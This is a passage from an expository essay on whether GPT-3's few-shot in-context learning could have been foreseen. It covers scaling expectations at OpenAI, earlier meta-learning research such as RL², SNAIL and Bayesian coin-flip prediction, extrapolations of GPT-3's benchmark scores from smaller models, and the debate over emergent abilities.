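The published introduction summarises the results and cites the scaling paper of January 2020, so the researchers cannot have finished it before then. Scientists often discover what their experiment was testing while they are writing it up, and a reader of the finished paper cannot tell whether that happened here. The experiment does look like a test of scale, since OpenAI trained seven smaller models on the same number of tokens for comparison. Together these needed about 515 petaflop/s-days of compute, a seventh of what GPT-3 took. But the researchers could have trained them at any time before they finished the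 paper, so the smaller models are not evidence of what anyone expected beforehand.

### Who predicted what

At the end of the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues list what each of them contributed. The list is useful because it separates predictions from discoveries:

| Who | Credit in the GPT-3 paper | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish | Made the first prediction that a very large model "should show continued gains" | Prediction about scale |
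| Alec Radford | "originally demonstrated few-shot learning occurs in language models" | Finding |
| Kaplan and McCandlish | "showed that larger models learn more quickly in-context" | Finding |
| Ilya Sutskever | "early advocate for scaling" large models of this type | Conviction about scale |
| Dario Amodei | "designed and led the research" | Leadership |

The only prediction in the list is of continued gains, which could mean a lower loss, better results on tasks, or both. The list uses the verbs "demonstrated" and "showed" for the work on learning from examples. Kaplan and McCandlish forecast the effects of scale and also measured how quickly models learn from a prompt, but the list presents these as separate achievements and doesn't date either.

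The credit to Radford fits GPT-2's translation and question-answering tests, though "demonstrated" is too strong a word because nobody repeated those tests without the examples. Radford may have run others that OpenAI never published. The acknowledgements also hint at unpublished work, thanking Harrison Edwards and Yura Burda, who were not among the paper's authors, for "discussions and experimentation with in-context learning". The prediction view would be much stronger if those experiments took place on smaller models before OpenAI trained GPT-3, because the company would then have had direct evidence that examples in a prompt helped. Experiments on GPT-3 itself would not be evidence of what anyone expected.

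The paper also thanks David Luan for early support in scaling up the project, and Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano for early discussions about scaling language models. All ten people who wrote the scaling paper were among the 31 who wrote the GPT-3 paper, so the GPT-3 team knew what the loss curves implied.

### What Amodei expected

Amodei has said more in public about his expectations than most of his colleagues have. In Patel's 2026 interview, he described an internal document he had called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It claimed that clever new methods matter little compared with a short list of basic factors. He remembered seven: the amount of computation, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at very large scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable. He said the document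 covered AI in general, including robotics and game-playing systems, rather than language models specifically.

Someone who believed this hypothesis in 2018 would have expected a much larger GPT to be much better, and would have wanted to train it on varied text. Amodei recalled that GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of books, generalised poorly, and that this changed only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad collection of web pages. But nothing on his list concerns prompts or examples, and the hypothesis would have been just as true if large models had always needed fine-tuning for each new task.

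Amodei's confidence came from seeing the same pattern in one field after another. In Patel's 2023 interview, he said he first noticed it at the Chinese company Baidu, where speech recognition systems kept improving as he made them larger and trained them for longer. He assumed at first that this was peculiar to speech, but between 2014 and 2017 he saw it in other areas, including the video game Dota and robotics. Kaplan seems to have come to the subject through a similar argument. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, Amodei recalled showing Kaplan, then a physics professor, results from AI models to make the point that they were very general.

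Even so, Amodei, one of the strongest believers in scaling at OpenAI, was not certain that it would ultimately succeed. He told Patel in 2026 that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, "this was a 50/50 thing", although he thought the odds were much better than other people believed. He was talking about whether scaling would eventually produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", which he now gives a 90 per cent chance of happening within ten years. He could have given even odds to that and still been nearly sure that a larger GPT-2 would make better use of its prompt, so the remark should not be read as his estimate for in-context learning.

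He was also unsure what to do after GPT-3. In the 2023 interview he said he had been "not prescient" about how much further scaling would go. When he first saw GPT-3, he thought it had captured much of the essence of language, and he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, might be a better use of resources than making the model larger.

### Was the expense a prediction?

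OpenAI has not published a forecast of GPT-3's few-shot scores from before the training run, but it does seem to have forecast the loss. In the Stanford lecture on the GPT models, someone asked how much was gained from such a large increase in size. The lecturer replied that GPT-3 should be judged by whether it matched the projections from smaller models, and that it did match them. The lecturer then appears to have said that OpenAI would otherwise have stopped the experiment, though the machine-made transcript is garbled at that sentence.

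The best reply to the missing forecast is that OpenAI would not have spent so much on a model it could afford to train only once without some idea of what it would do. Brown and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days to train, compared with tens for a model the size of GPT-2. When they found that a bug had left some test material in the training text, they could not afford to train the model again, so they dropped several of the affected tests from the paper.

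Those reasons could have been two documented results that OpenAI already knew: loss fell predictably with model size, and GPT-2's scores without fine-tuning had risen with size too. These results were enough to justify a much larger model even if demonstrations in the prompt added nothing, because a better predictor of text would also have been a better starting point for fine-tuning. The expense is strong evidence that OpenAI expected a more capable model, but much weaker evidence that it expected one that could learn a new task from a few dozen examples.

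Some of the project's other choices point more directly to in-context learning. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, and they tested whether it could adapt to invented tasks, such as removing stray symbols from a word, that were unlikely to have appeared in its training data. They were clearly looking for the ability by then, but they could have made both choices after training the model. Doubling the context window is the choice most closely tied to few-shot prompts among those they had to make before training. But OpenAI had also doubled it between GPT-1 and GPT-2, and the GPT-2 paper lists that change among the technical details without mentioning examples in the prompt.

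## The case that meta-learning research had predicted it

Researchers outside OpenAI may also have predicted in-context learning. Since about 1990, researchers had been building neural networks that learn from examples while their weights stay fixed, and in 2019 a group at the AI company DeepMind published a general argument for why training should produce such networks. If that argument covers language models, GPT-3's few-shot learning was a large-scale example of a known effect. Whether it does depends mostly on the training data, because the earlier researchers designed their tasks to produce this kind of learning, while OpenAI used web pages.

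### How a network can learn while its weights stay fixed

A trained network's weights are the same for every input, but its activations, the intermediate results it computes, vary with the input.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries some activations from each step to the next. Suppose training has produced weights that add 1 to one of these activations whenever the input is "heads" and otherwise leave it unchanged. After 100 coin flips, that activation holds the number of heads. The network can use this count to predict the next flip, and it will predict better after 100 flips than after two, even though the weights, which contain the counting rule, haven't changed. A transformer such as GPT-3 has no running memory of this sort, but at each token it can use the activations it computed for earlier tokens, which serve the same purpose.

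Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, described how to turn an ordinary learning procedure into a network with fixed weights. Start with a network that has a single weight, and a program that updates the weight after each example:

new weight = f(input, output, error, old weight)

The update rule f is a function, so a large enough neural network can approximate it. A recurrent network can therefore replace the program, computing the new value at each step and passing it to the next step as an activation. To use the value, the network multiplies the input by that activation. Everything that used to change during learning is now an activation, and the fixed weights hold only the learning rule.

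If a learning rule can be stored in a network's weights, then ordinary training, which adjusts weights to reduce errors, can find a good rule without anyone having to write one. Younger and colleagues called a recurrent network with random weights "simply a very inefficient learning machine", which training could improve. The training method could stay the same, but the data had to contain examples of many different functions instead of just one. GPT-3, introduced nineteen years later, fits this description rather well, because it was trained with a standard method on data that contains many tasks.

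### Learning from hand-built tasks

Their simplest tasks were the 16 Boolean functions that take two true-or-false values and return a third. AND, for example, returns true only when both inputs are true. The network was trained on 256 random examples of one function, then 256 of another, and so on. At each step it received the two inputs and the correct answer to the previous example, and had to output the answer to the current one. It could identify the function only from the earlier answers.

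Of the recurrent networks tested, only the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has cells for holding a value over many steps, succeeded on all the tasks. Once trained, it needed about ten examples to adapt to a new Boolean function. A larger LSTM learned quadratic functions of two variables, each defined by six coefficients, from 30 to 35 examples. Six exact examples are enough in principle, so the procedure it had learned worked but was not especially efficient.

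Younger and colleagues found that the Boolean network's memory cells represented the 16 functions as a four-digit binary code. Quadratic functions vary continuously, so the network trained on them could not have seen them all, and its memory cells held continuous values. The same method had thus produced one network that identified which known function it had been given and another that estimated new functions.

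Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, moved from functions to images. They used Omniglot, a collection of more than 1,600 handwritten characters. In each training episode, the network saw images of five characters in random order and had to assign each image one of five arbitrary labels. With each image, it also received the correct label for the previous one. The researchers shuffled the labels between episodes, so a character could be number 2 in one episode and number 5 in the next. This made it useless to memorise labels across episodes.

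After 100,000 episodes, training stopped and the network was tested on characters it had never seen. It labelled characters correctly 82.8 per cent of the time on their second appearance and 98.1 per cent on their tenth. People who tried the same task without taking notes got 57.3 and 92.4 per cent. A network with no memory stayed at about 20 per cent, the level of chance.

In November 2016 two groups extended the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system receives rewards instead of correct answers. Both groups used bandit problems, in which a player has a fixed number of pulls on a row of slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. The player has to use some pulls to find out which machine is best and the rest on the machine that looks best so far.

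In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on thousands of slot-machine problems, each with new payout chances. At every step the network received its last action, the reward, the current state of the problem (which matters in tasks such as mazes) and a signal for the end of a round. With ten machines and 100 pulls, it averaged 83.5 payouts on new problems. Random play averaged 49.9, and the Gittins index, a mathematical method that is optimal for a closely related version of the problem, averaged 82.8. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network scored 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, it matched the method's score, so the network was capable of the better strategy but had not learned it through reinforcement learning.

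In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a network to choose between two slot machines. The network received its last action, the last reward and the number of the current pull. After training it on 20,000 problems of 100 pulls each, they froze its weights and tested it on 300 new problems. It beat two standard methods, though not the Gittins index. Its performance fell to chance when they removed only the reward from its input, a kind of check that the GPT-2 translation test did not include.

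The system that most resembles GPT-3 on the surface is SNAIL, which Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017). They suspected that recurrent networks performed poorly because everything they had seen had to pass through the same memory at every step. SNAIL used causal attention, modelled on the transformer's, which lets a network look directly at any earlier item but never ahead, together with other layers that gather information from earlier steps. Its input was laid out like a few-shot prompt, with a series of labelled images followed by an unlabelled one that the network had to label. When SNAIL had to tell apart 20 unfamiliar Omniglot characters after seeing one labelled example of each, it got 97.64 per cent right.

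Some of this research also involved language. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) built a network that takes a few labelled examples and an unlabelled one and predicts the missing label, with no fine-tuning for new classes. They tested it mainly on images, but also on a one-shot task they made from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Because they constructed these tasks to teach learning from examples, their results didn't show whether plain next-word prediction would teach the same thing.

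### Coins, log loss and Bayesian prediction

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave a general explanation of why such training works. In its simplest form, the explanation covers any predictor with a memory that trains on sequences from many sources and minimises log loss, the loss OpenAI used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. The paper's main example is a coin with an unknown bias.

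For each training sequence, a program picks a coin whose chance of heads, p, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. It flips the coin several times. The network predicts each flip before receiving it, but is not given p. The program then clears the network's memory and picks another coin.

Suppose a sequence starts with 7 heads in 8 flips. A long training run will include many such sequences, most from coins that strongly favour heads and some from fairer coins that happened to land heads unusually often. Log loss on the next flip is lowest if the network's predicted probability of heads equals the fraction of these sequences that continue with another head.

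To calculate the fraction, note that a coin with chance p produces a particular sequence of n flips, h of them heads, with probability p^h × (1 − p)^(n−h). Averaging over all the coins gives

P(these n flips) = ∫₀¹ p^h (1 − p)^(n−h) dp = h! (n − h)! / (n + 1)!

The probability of the same flips followed by one more head is, by the same formula,

P(these n flips, then heads) = (h + 1)! (n − h)! / (n + 2)!

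Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next flip is heads:

P(heads next | h heads in n flips) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

After 7 heads in 8 flips, the best prediction for the probability of heads is 8/10, or 0.8. A network that predicts 0.8 has an average loss of 0.500 on the next flip. Predicting the observed frequency, 7/8 or 0.875, is slightly overconfident and gives a loss of 0.523, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.693. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the network towards 0.8 in this case, towards 2/3 after a single head, and towards 1/2 before any flips. Because the best prediction changes with the flips seen so far, the network has to keep track of heads and tails in its activations to reach the lowest loss, although its only task is to predict the next flip.

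Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 cells on 100,000 sequences of ten coin flips. In theory, the memory of an ideal predictor forms a grid in which each point stands for a number of heads and a number of tails, so heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same point. They plotted the trained LSTM's memory states and found a very similar grid, although nobody had programmed the network to count.

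The argument works in the same way if tasks take the place of coins. The best prediction is then

P(next | past) = Σ P(task | past) × P(next | task, past)

where the sum runs over all the tasks in the training data. The predictor considers what each task would lead it to expect next, and gives more weight to the tasks that fit the sequence so far. This is Bayesian inference. The network doesn't have to calculate the sum explicitly, because training rewards it only for giving approximately the right answer.

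The formula also shows where a learner's sense of a natural pattern comes from. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 could continue with 5, but also with 29, because a fourth-degree polynomial produces 1, 2, 3, 4, 29. A network trained on many sequences will predict 5 if simple counting was much more common in them than that polynomial.

Ortega and colleagues also give a bound on the extra loss from not being given the task in advance. Over a whole sequence, the ideal predictor's total loss exceeds that of a predictor given the task from the start by at most −log P(task), where P(task) is the task's share of the training sequences. The extra loss is at most 6.9 for a task that makes up one sequence in a thousand and at most 13.8 for one in a million, so even a very rare task should not take much evidence to identify. If a task never occurs in training, its share is zero and the bound is infinite, so any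 success depends on how the network generalises.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates the argument and calls the result "in-context learning". That label makes the 2019 argument look more like a forecast of GPT-3 than it was, because the term comes from the GPT-3 paper.

Even for tasks that occur in training, the result assumes that the network can represent the best predictor and that training finds it. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption". For example, training did not find the best strategy for the RL² network with 50 slot machines. Ortega and colleagues also say that accuracy on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well the network generalises.

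### Who chooses the tasks?

Ortega and colleagues write that meta-learning "crucially relies on the skillful design of the class of tasks". Much can depend on a small choice. In the Omniglot experiment, Santoro and colleagues shuffled the labels between episodes. If each character had kept the same label, the network could have stored the labels in its weights, and training would have done little to make it learn from the examples in each episode.

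The 2019 paper gives no general way to work out which properties of the data lead to which abilities, and Ortega and colleagues say they knew of no adequate formal language for the problem. A specialist who had read the paper in May 2019 and then looked through OpenAI's collection of web pages could not have calculated whether a model trained on those pages would learn from examples.

In web text, unlike in the designed tasks, nobody marks where one task ends and the next begins. In the coin experiment, a program cleared the network's memory before every new coin. When Santoro and colleagues left the memory uncleared between episodes, the network learned five characters per episode much more slowly, although the difference was small with ten characters and longer episodes. Brown and colleagues often packed several short documents into a single training passage, with a marker between them,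 and relied on GPT-3 to learn that text before the marker was irrelevant. The Boolean experiment of 2001 gave some reason to think this could work. The function changed every 256 examples without any signal, and the network's error jumped at each change and then quickly fell again.

The content of web pages raises a harder problem. SNAIL was trained and tested on rows of labelled examples. GPT-3's few-shot prompts were also rows of examples, but ordinary web pages look nothing like that. Near the start of their paper, Brown and colleagues include a diagram of GPT-3 training on sequences with repeated tasks, but they note in the caption that these sequences are not meant to be "representative of the data a model would see during pre-training", only to show that a single text sometimes contains the same sub-task several times. The meta-learning argument requires this to happen often enough,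 and in enough different forms, for a habit of learning from earlier examples to be useful, and nobody could tell from the theory whether it did.

Ortega and colleagues came closest to a prediction in a short passage on what they call "spontaneous meta-learning". If a network with a limited number of possible memory states reads an endless stream of data from a single source, at least one of those states must recur again and again. The stream can be divided at each recurrence into pieces that all begin with the network's memory in the same state, as if a program had reset it. The source can be in a different hidden state at the start of each piece, and that hidden state serves as the task. A network can therefore meta-learn even if nobody has designed any tasks for it. Ortega and colleagues add that the network's designers cannot then easily control what it learns, which they regard as an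 open problem for AI safety.

The passage does not mention text and applies to almost any long stream of data, though a reader who knows about GPT-3 may read it as a description of a language model. No one could have inferred from it that web pages in particular would teach a model to translate from examples, or that the ability would be weak at 1.5 billion parameters and strong at 175 billion. The networks in the bandit and coin experiments were tiny, and they learned very well from the few kinds of task they trained on.

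Still, most of the argument had been published by May 2019. Radford and colleagues had argued in February that ordinary text is full of tasks, and that a language model would learn to infer and perform them. The DeepMind paper explained why a predictor trained on many tasks should learn to adapt to the one in front of it. Anyone who combined these arguments would have had good reason to expect a better GPT-2 to learn better from its prompt, a year before OpenAI published that result.

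### GPT-3's debt to RL²

OpenAI's researchers were well placed to make the connection. Most of the RL² team, including Ilya Sutskever, were affiliated with OpenAI, and some of the work on SNAIL took place there. Sutskever also co-wrote the GPT-2 paper with five others.

Yet that paper mentions meta-learning only in passing. Radford and colleagues bring it up when they count each task with its dataset as a single training example, and again when they list earlier ways of making a system's output depend on the task. In the second passage they cite MAML, which trains a network's starting weights so that a few further updates will adapt it to a new task. GPT-2 did not update its weights when it read a prompt. They do not cite RL², SNAIL or any of the other experiments described above in which the weights stay fixed. In early 2019, OpenAI had the relevant expertise and a model that used examples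 in its prompt, but its paper did not connect the two.

In their survey of related work, Brown and colleagues explicitly link GPT-3 to earlier meta-learning research. They describe its method as filling the model's context with earlier examples, and say it is "most structurally similar to RL2" and also resembles the 2001 work of Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell. All three have an outer loop and an inner loop, and the inner loop works only through the model's activations.

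GPT-3 resembles RL² only in structure. The RL² network was trained for reward on bandit problems and mazes that researchers had generated, and it had to choose its own actions and learn from the results. GPT-3 was trained to predict text and was given demonstrations in its prompt. SNAIL's image task is closer to GPT-3 in both respects, and SNAIL also used attention, but the paragraph that compares GPT-3 with RL² does not mention SNAIL.

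Brown and colleagues note, as the GPT-2 paper does, that it is hard to assemble enough labelled tasks by hand. They write that training on text at a large enough scale "appears to offer a 'natural' broad distribution of tasks". The earlier meta-learning work had not taken this step. GPT-2's researchers had proposed something close to it, and GPT-3's results were much stronger evidence for it. Brown and colleagues still suggest that future researchers might generate a broader set of explicit tasks, which would bring back some of the deliberate design.

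It is unclear when OpenAI began to think of GPT-3 in terms of meta-learning. The GPT-3 paper says that Pranav Shyam, advised by Sutskever, "assisted with connections to few-shot learning and meta-learning literature". He may have helped shape the experiments from the start, or helped place finished results in context. The lecturer in the Stanford talk on the GPT models said GPT-3's "primary insight" was that the training process can be interpreted as meta-learning, but that interpretation could have come before or after the training run. In the paper's introduction, Brown and colleagues cite GPT-2 and the scaling results to explain why they expected in-context learning to improve with scale, but they cite none of the earlier meta-learning experiments there.

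## How far GPT-3's few-shot scores could be foreseen

Neither OpenAI nor the meta-learning researchers published a forecast of how well GPT-3 would do with demonstrations in its prompt. But Brown and colleagues tested seven smaller models alongside GPT-3, so a reader can estimate GPT-3's scores from the smaller models' scores and compare the estimate with the actual results. The size of the error helps show how surprising GPT-3's scores were.

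### Eight models and three kinds of prompt

The eight models have 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They all trained on 300 billion tokens and have the same context window. Most are about two or three times the size of the one before, but GPT-3 is more than 13 times the size of the second largest. A forecaster would most want extra data from models between those two sizes.

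Brown and colleagues gave each model zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts, and call the number of demonstrations in a few-shot prompt K. Where a dataset had separate development and test questions, they tried several values of K on the development questions and used the best one on the test questions. A larger K was usually but not always better. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, usually averaged per token. For open questions, the model wrote its own answer, and on some tasks, including arithmetic, it got credit only if the answer was exactly right.

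### Scores that rose smoothly

The log loss fell as the scaling laws had led OpenAI to expect. Brown and colleagues added six very small models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters, and plotted loss against training compute. The earlier power law continued for another two orders of magnitude with only a slight departure, if any.

Averaged across 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy, zero-shot scores also rose steadily with model size, and few-shot scores rose faster. Brown and colleagues warn against treating this average as a rigorous benchmark. It would also hide most surprises on individual tasks, since a 50-point jump on one task would raise it by only 1.2 points.

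Results on some individual tasks also changed smoothly with model size. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the models had to answer from memory, scores climbed steadily, and GPT-3 reached 64.3 per cent zero-shot, 68.0 one-shot and 71.2 few-shot. The best fine-tuned system, which could search 21 million documents, had scored 68.0. In another test, the models wrote short news articles after seeing three real ones in the prompt, and people judged whether a human or a model had written each article. People were right 76 per cent of the time for the smallest model, 55 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model and 52 per cent for GPT-3. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

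The full results allow a closer look at three tasks. In Winogrande, the model must choose which of two things an ambiguous word refers to, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The second task is a set of 374 multiple-choice analogy questions of a kind once used in the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Guessing gives 20 per cent, and the average applicant scored 57 per cent. The third task is adding two numbers below 100.

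| Parameters | Winogrande, zero-shot | Winogrande, few-shot | Analogies, zero-shot | Analogies, few-shot | Addition, zero-shot | Addition, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 52.0 | 51.3 | 35.6 | 30.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 350 million | 52.1 | 52.6 | 39.0 | 40.4 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| 760 million | 57.4 | 57.5 | 45.2 | 42.8 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 58.7 | 59.1 | 44.1 | 40.6 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
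| 2.7 billion | 62.3 | 62.6 | 50.0 | 48.4 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 64.5 | 67.4 | 49.2 | 51.9 | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 67.9 | 70.0 | 52.7 | 53.5 | 15.4 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 70.2 | 77.7 | 53.7 | 65.2 | 76.9 | 100.0 |

One can make a crude forecast for GPT-3 by plotting the few-shot scores of the models with 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters against the logarithm of model size, then extending a straight line to 175 billion. This gives about 82 per cent on Winogrande, where GPT-3 scored 77.7, and about 62 on the analogies, where it scored 65.2. Someone with the smaller models could therefore have predicted roughly how well GPT-3 would do on both tasks.

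It would have been much harder to predict how much the demonstrations would add to the score. In the models up to 13 billion parameters, they never added as much as 3 points on either task, and they often lowered the score on the analogies. In GPT-3 they added 7.5 points on Winogrande and 11.5 on the analogies. A researcher who had only tested models up to 13 billion parameters could reasonably have concluded that few-shot prompts were hardly worth using for tasks like these.

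SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, would have given a better idea of how GPT-3 would score. Demonstrations raised the smallest model's average by 9.6 points, the 13-billion-parameter model's by 12.5 and GPT-3's by 15.0, to 73.2 on the development questions. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight demonstrations per task to outscore BERT-Large, an earlier model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples.

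The benefit of demonstrations also varied greatly between tasks that look alike. TriviaQA and WebQuestions both ask for facts from memory, but demonstrations raised GPT-3's score by 7 points on TriviaQA and by 27 on WebQuestions, from 14.4 to 41.5 per cent. Brown and colleagues suggest that the style of the questions or answers in WebQuestions was unfamiliar to the model. On the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, GPT-3 scored 51.4 per cent without demonstrations and 51.5 per cent with them.

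A larger model could even do worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the zero-shot score fell from 66.2 per cent at 13 billion parameters to 60.5 at 175 billion, while the few-shot score rose from 70.2 to 77.5.

### Arithmetic, ANLI and WiC

Arithmetic showed the most abrupt improvement with model size. Brown and colleagues wrote ten tests, each with 2,000 random problems such as "What is 48 plus 76?" With demonstrations, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 98.9 per cent of two-digit subtractions, 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions and 94.2 per cent of three-digit subtractions. It got about a quarter of four-digit problems right and a tenth of five-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter model got about half of the two-digit problems right and less than 10 per cent of everything else.

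Brown and colleagues describe a significant jump between the two largest models, but the scores for two-digit addition suggest that the steepest rise came earlier. Few-shot accuracy rose by 44 points between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, roughly one doubling in size, and by about 44 more over the nearly four doublings from 13 billion to GPT-3. The final jump looks sudden partly because there were no models of intermediate size.

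The rise would still have been hard to predict. A straight line through the 2.7-billion and 6.7-billion models, drawn as before, gives about 23 per cent for GPT-3, which is far too low. A forecaster who also had the 13-billion model would have expected a nearly perfect score and been about right. But nothing in the smaller models' scores indicated that the 13-billion model would change the forecast so much.

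Scores were even harder to foresee because more demonstrations did not always raise them. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 55.5 per cent of two-digit additions after 50 demonstrations, but 73.0 per cent after one. The 2.7-billion and 6.7-billion models also did better with one. GPT-3 did better with 50, but it had almost no room to improve because it already scored 99.6 per cent with one.

On ANLI, the smaller models' scores gave no sign that GPT-3 would do better than guessing. The test is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its writers chose examples that earlier models had got wrong. Guessing gives about 33 per cent, and every model smaller than GPT-3 scored about that, with or without demonstrations. In the third and hardest round, GPT-3 scored 40.2 per cent few-shot, compared with 48.3 for the best fine-tuned system. Brown and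 colleagues put the random error at about 1.2 points, so GPT-3's improvement over guessing is too large to be explained by random error. In the second round it scored 34.0, barely above guessing.

GPT-3 did no better than chance on WiC, a task that involves deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It scored 49.4 per cent few-shot, and guessing would score 50. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings, but none worked well. They noticed that GPT-3 was weak on several tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, and suggested that the cause might be its design, since it reads only from left to right. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) later reported that Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM, which also reads from left to right, scored above chance on WiC. OpenAI's researchers had the scores of all eight GPT-3 models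 but could not tell from them whether a larger model would succeed.

### LAMBADA, where a small trial would have misled

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when that word depends on context from well before the final sentence. Progress on it seemed to be slowing just before GPT-3. Bisk and colleagues observed that doubling the size of the largest models, to 17 billion parameters, had improved scores by only 1.5 points, and they argued that adding ever more hardware and data was not the way forward.

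The critics' figure of 1.5 points per doubling in model size can be used to forecast GPT-3's score. The 17-billion-parameter model scored 68.0 per cent, and GPT-3 is a little over three doublings larger, so it should have scored about 73. Its zero-shot score was 76.2, only about 3 points above the forecast. The trend did not predict its few-shot score of 86.4.

The extra 10 points came from a change in format as well as from demonstrations. Each passage ends after one more word, but an ordinary language model gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. With GPT-2, Radford and colleagues had addressed this by banning a list of common words as answers. Brown and colleagues instead rewrote each passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise. In one example, Alice goes to visit her friend, whose name is left blank, and an arrow and the answer "Bob" follow. From several such examples,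 a model can infer that the answer must be exactly one word.

The same prompts lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 per cent. Blanks and arrows make a story look less like the model's training text, and a model that cannot use the examples gets nothing in return. If OpenAI had tested the idea only on a 125-million-parameter model to save money, it would have been sensible to drop it.

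One-shot prompts did worse than zero-shot prompts at every model size, and GPT-3 itself fell from 76.2 to 72.5 per cent. Brown and colleagues suggest that all the models need several examples to recognise the pattern. A quick test of the format, with either a small model or a single demonstration, would therefore have wrongly suggested that it didn't help.

A somewhat larger trial could have shown OpenAI that the format worked, though, provided it used enough demonstrations. With a few-shot prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter model, less than a sixtieth of GPT-3's size, beat the 17-billion-parameter model that had held the record.

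### Had GPT-3 seen the answers?

A bug left some test material in GPT-3's training text, so the model might have memorised some of the answers. Larger models can memorise more, so memorisation alone might make their scores jump.

Brown and colleagues checked whether test items had appeared in GPT-3's training text. They flagged any item that shared a run of 13 words with that text and scored GPT-3 on the rest. They flagged more than half of the items on a quarter of the benchmarks, but scores on the unflagged items were mostly about the same as on the full benchmarks. In many cases the training text contained the passage a question was about, but not the question or its answer.

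LAMBADA had substantial real overlap with the training data, but GPT-3's score on the clean items was within 0.5 per cent of its score on the full set. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the score was 3 points lower on the clean items. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, which suggests that the flagged questions were simply easier. Brown and colleagues still marked the PIQA results with an asterisk. They did the same for Winograd, an older pronoun test, after finding 132 of its 273 items in the training data.

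Memorisation cannot explain GPT-3's arithmetic. A search of the training data found 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions and 2 of the subtractions. GPT-3's mistakes were also the kind people make when they calculate, such as not carrying a 1.

### Are the jumps real?

Ganguli and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that models such as GPT-3 combine a predictable loss with "unpredictable specific capabilities, inputs, and outputs". The predictable loss encourages companies to build larger models, but the unpredictability makes it hard to know what will happen when people use them.

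In a 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Their examples included GPT-3's arithmetic. The Stanford survey of foundation models used a looser definition, which required only that nobody had explicitly built the behaviour in. In-context learning easily meets the Stanford definition. Whether it meets Wei and colleagues' definition is less clear, since GPT-2 already had some of it and the average few-shot score rose smoothly.

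Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed the whole idea in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has four characters, the model gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The probability that the whole answer is right is

P(exact answer) = p × p × p × p = p⁴

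If p rises in equal steps from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9 as models get larger, the share of exact answers goes from 0.8 per cent to 13 per cent to 66 per cent. The models improve steadily, but a chart of exact answers stays near zero at first and then rises sharply. The effect is stronger for longer answers.

Small test sets can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. A model that solves one problem in 10,000 will most likely score zero on a test of 2,000, the same as a model that cannot do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues gave models from the GPT-3 family multiplication and addition problems and measured how far each answer was from the correct one, instead of whether it matched exactly. On this measure, the jumps largely became smooth curves. When they used more test problems, they also found that the smaller models' accuracy was above zero.

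The two-digit addition scores in the GPT-3 paper allow a rough test of this argument. About half of the sums have three digits and nearly all the rest have two. If they are all treated as three-digit answers, the cube root of the exact score approximates the accuracy per digit. This is 0.45 for the 2.7-billion-parameter model, 0.49 for the 6.7-billion model, 0.82 for the 13-billion model and 1 for GPT-3. These figures rise more gently than the exact scores, but most of the increase between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters remains. The calculation is crude, because errors in neighbouring digits are not independent and one of GPT-3's tokens can cover several digits. Brown and colleagues also report only one model of each size, so some of the unevenness could be chance. Even so, the scoring rule does not seem to account for all of it.

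Another reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that people often want exact answers, since an invoice with one wrong digit is wrong. Du and colleagues made a different objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They found that on some tasks, models stayed at chance until their training loss fell below a certain value, then improved. This pattern remained with smoother measures.

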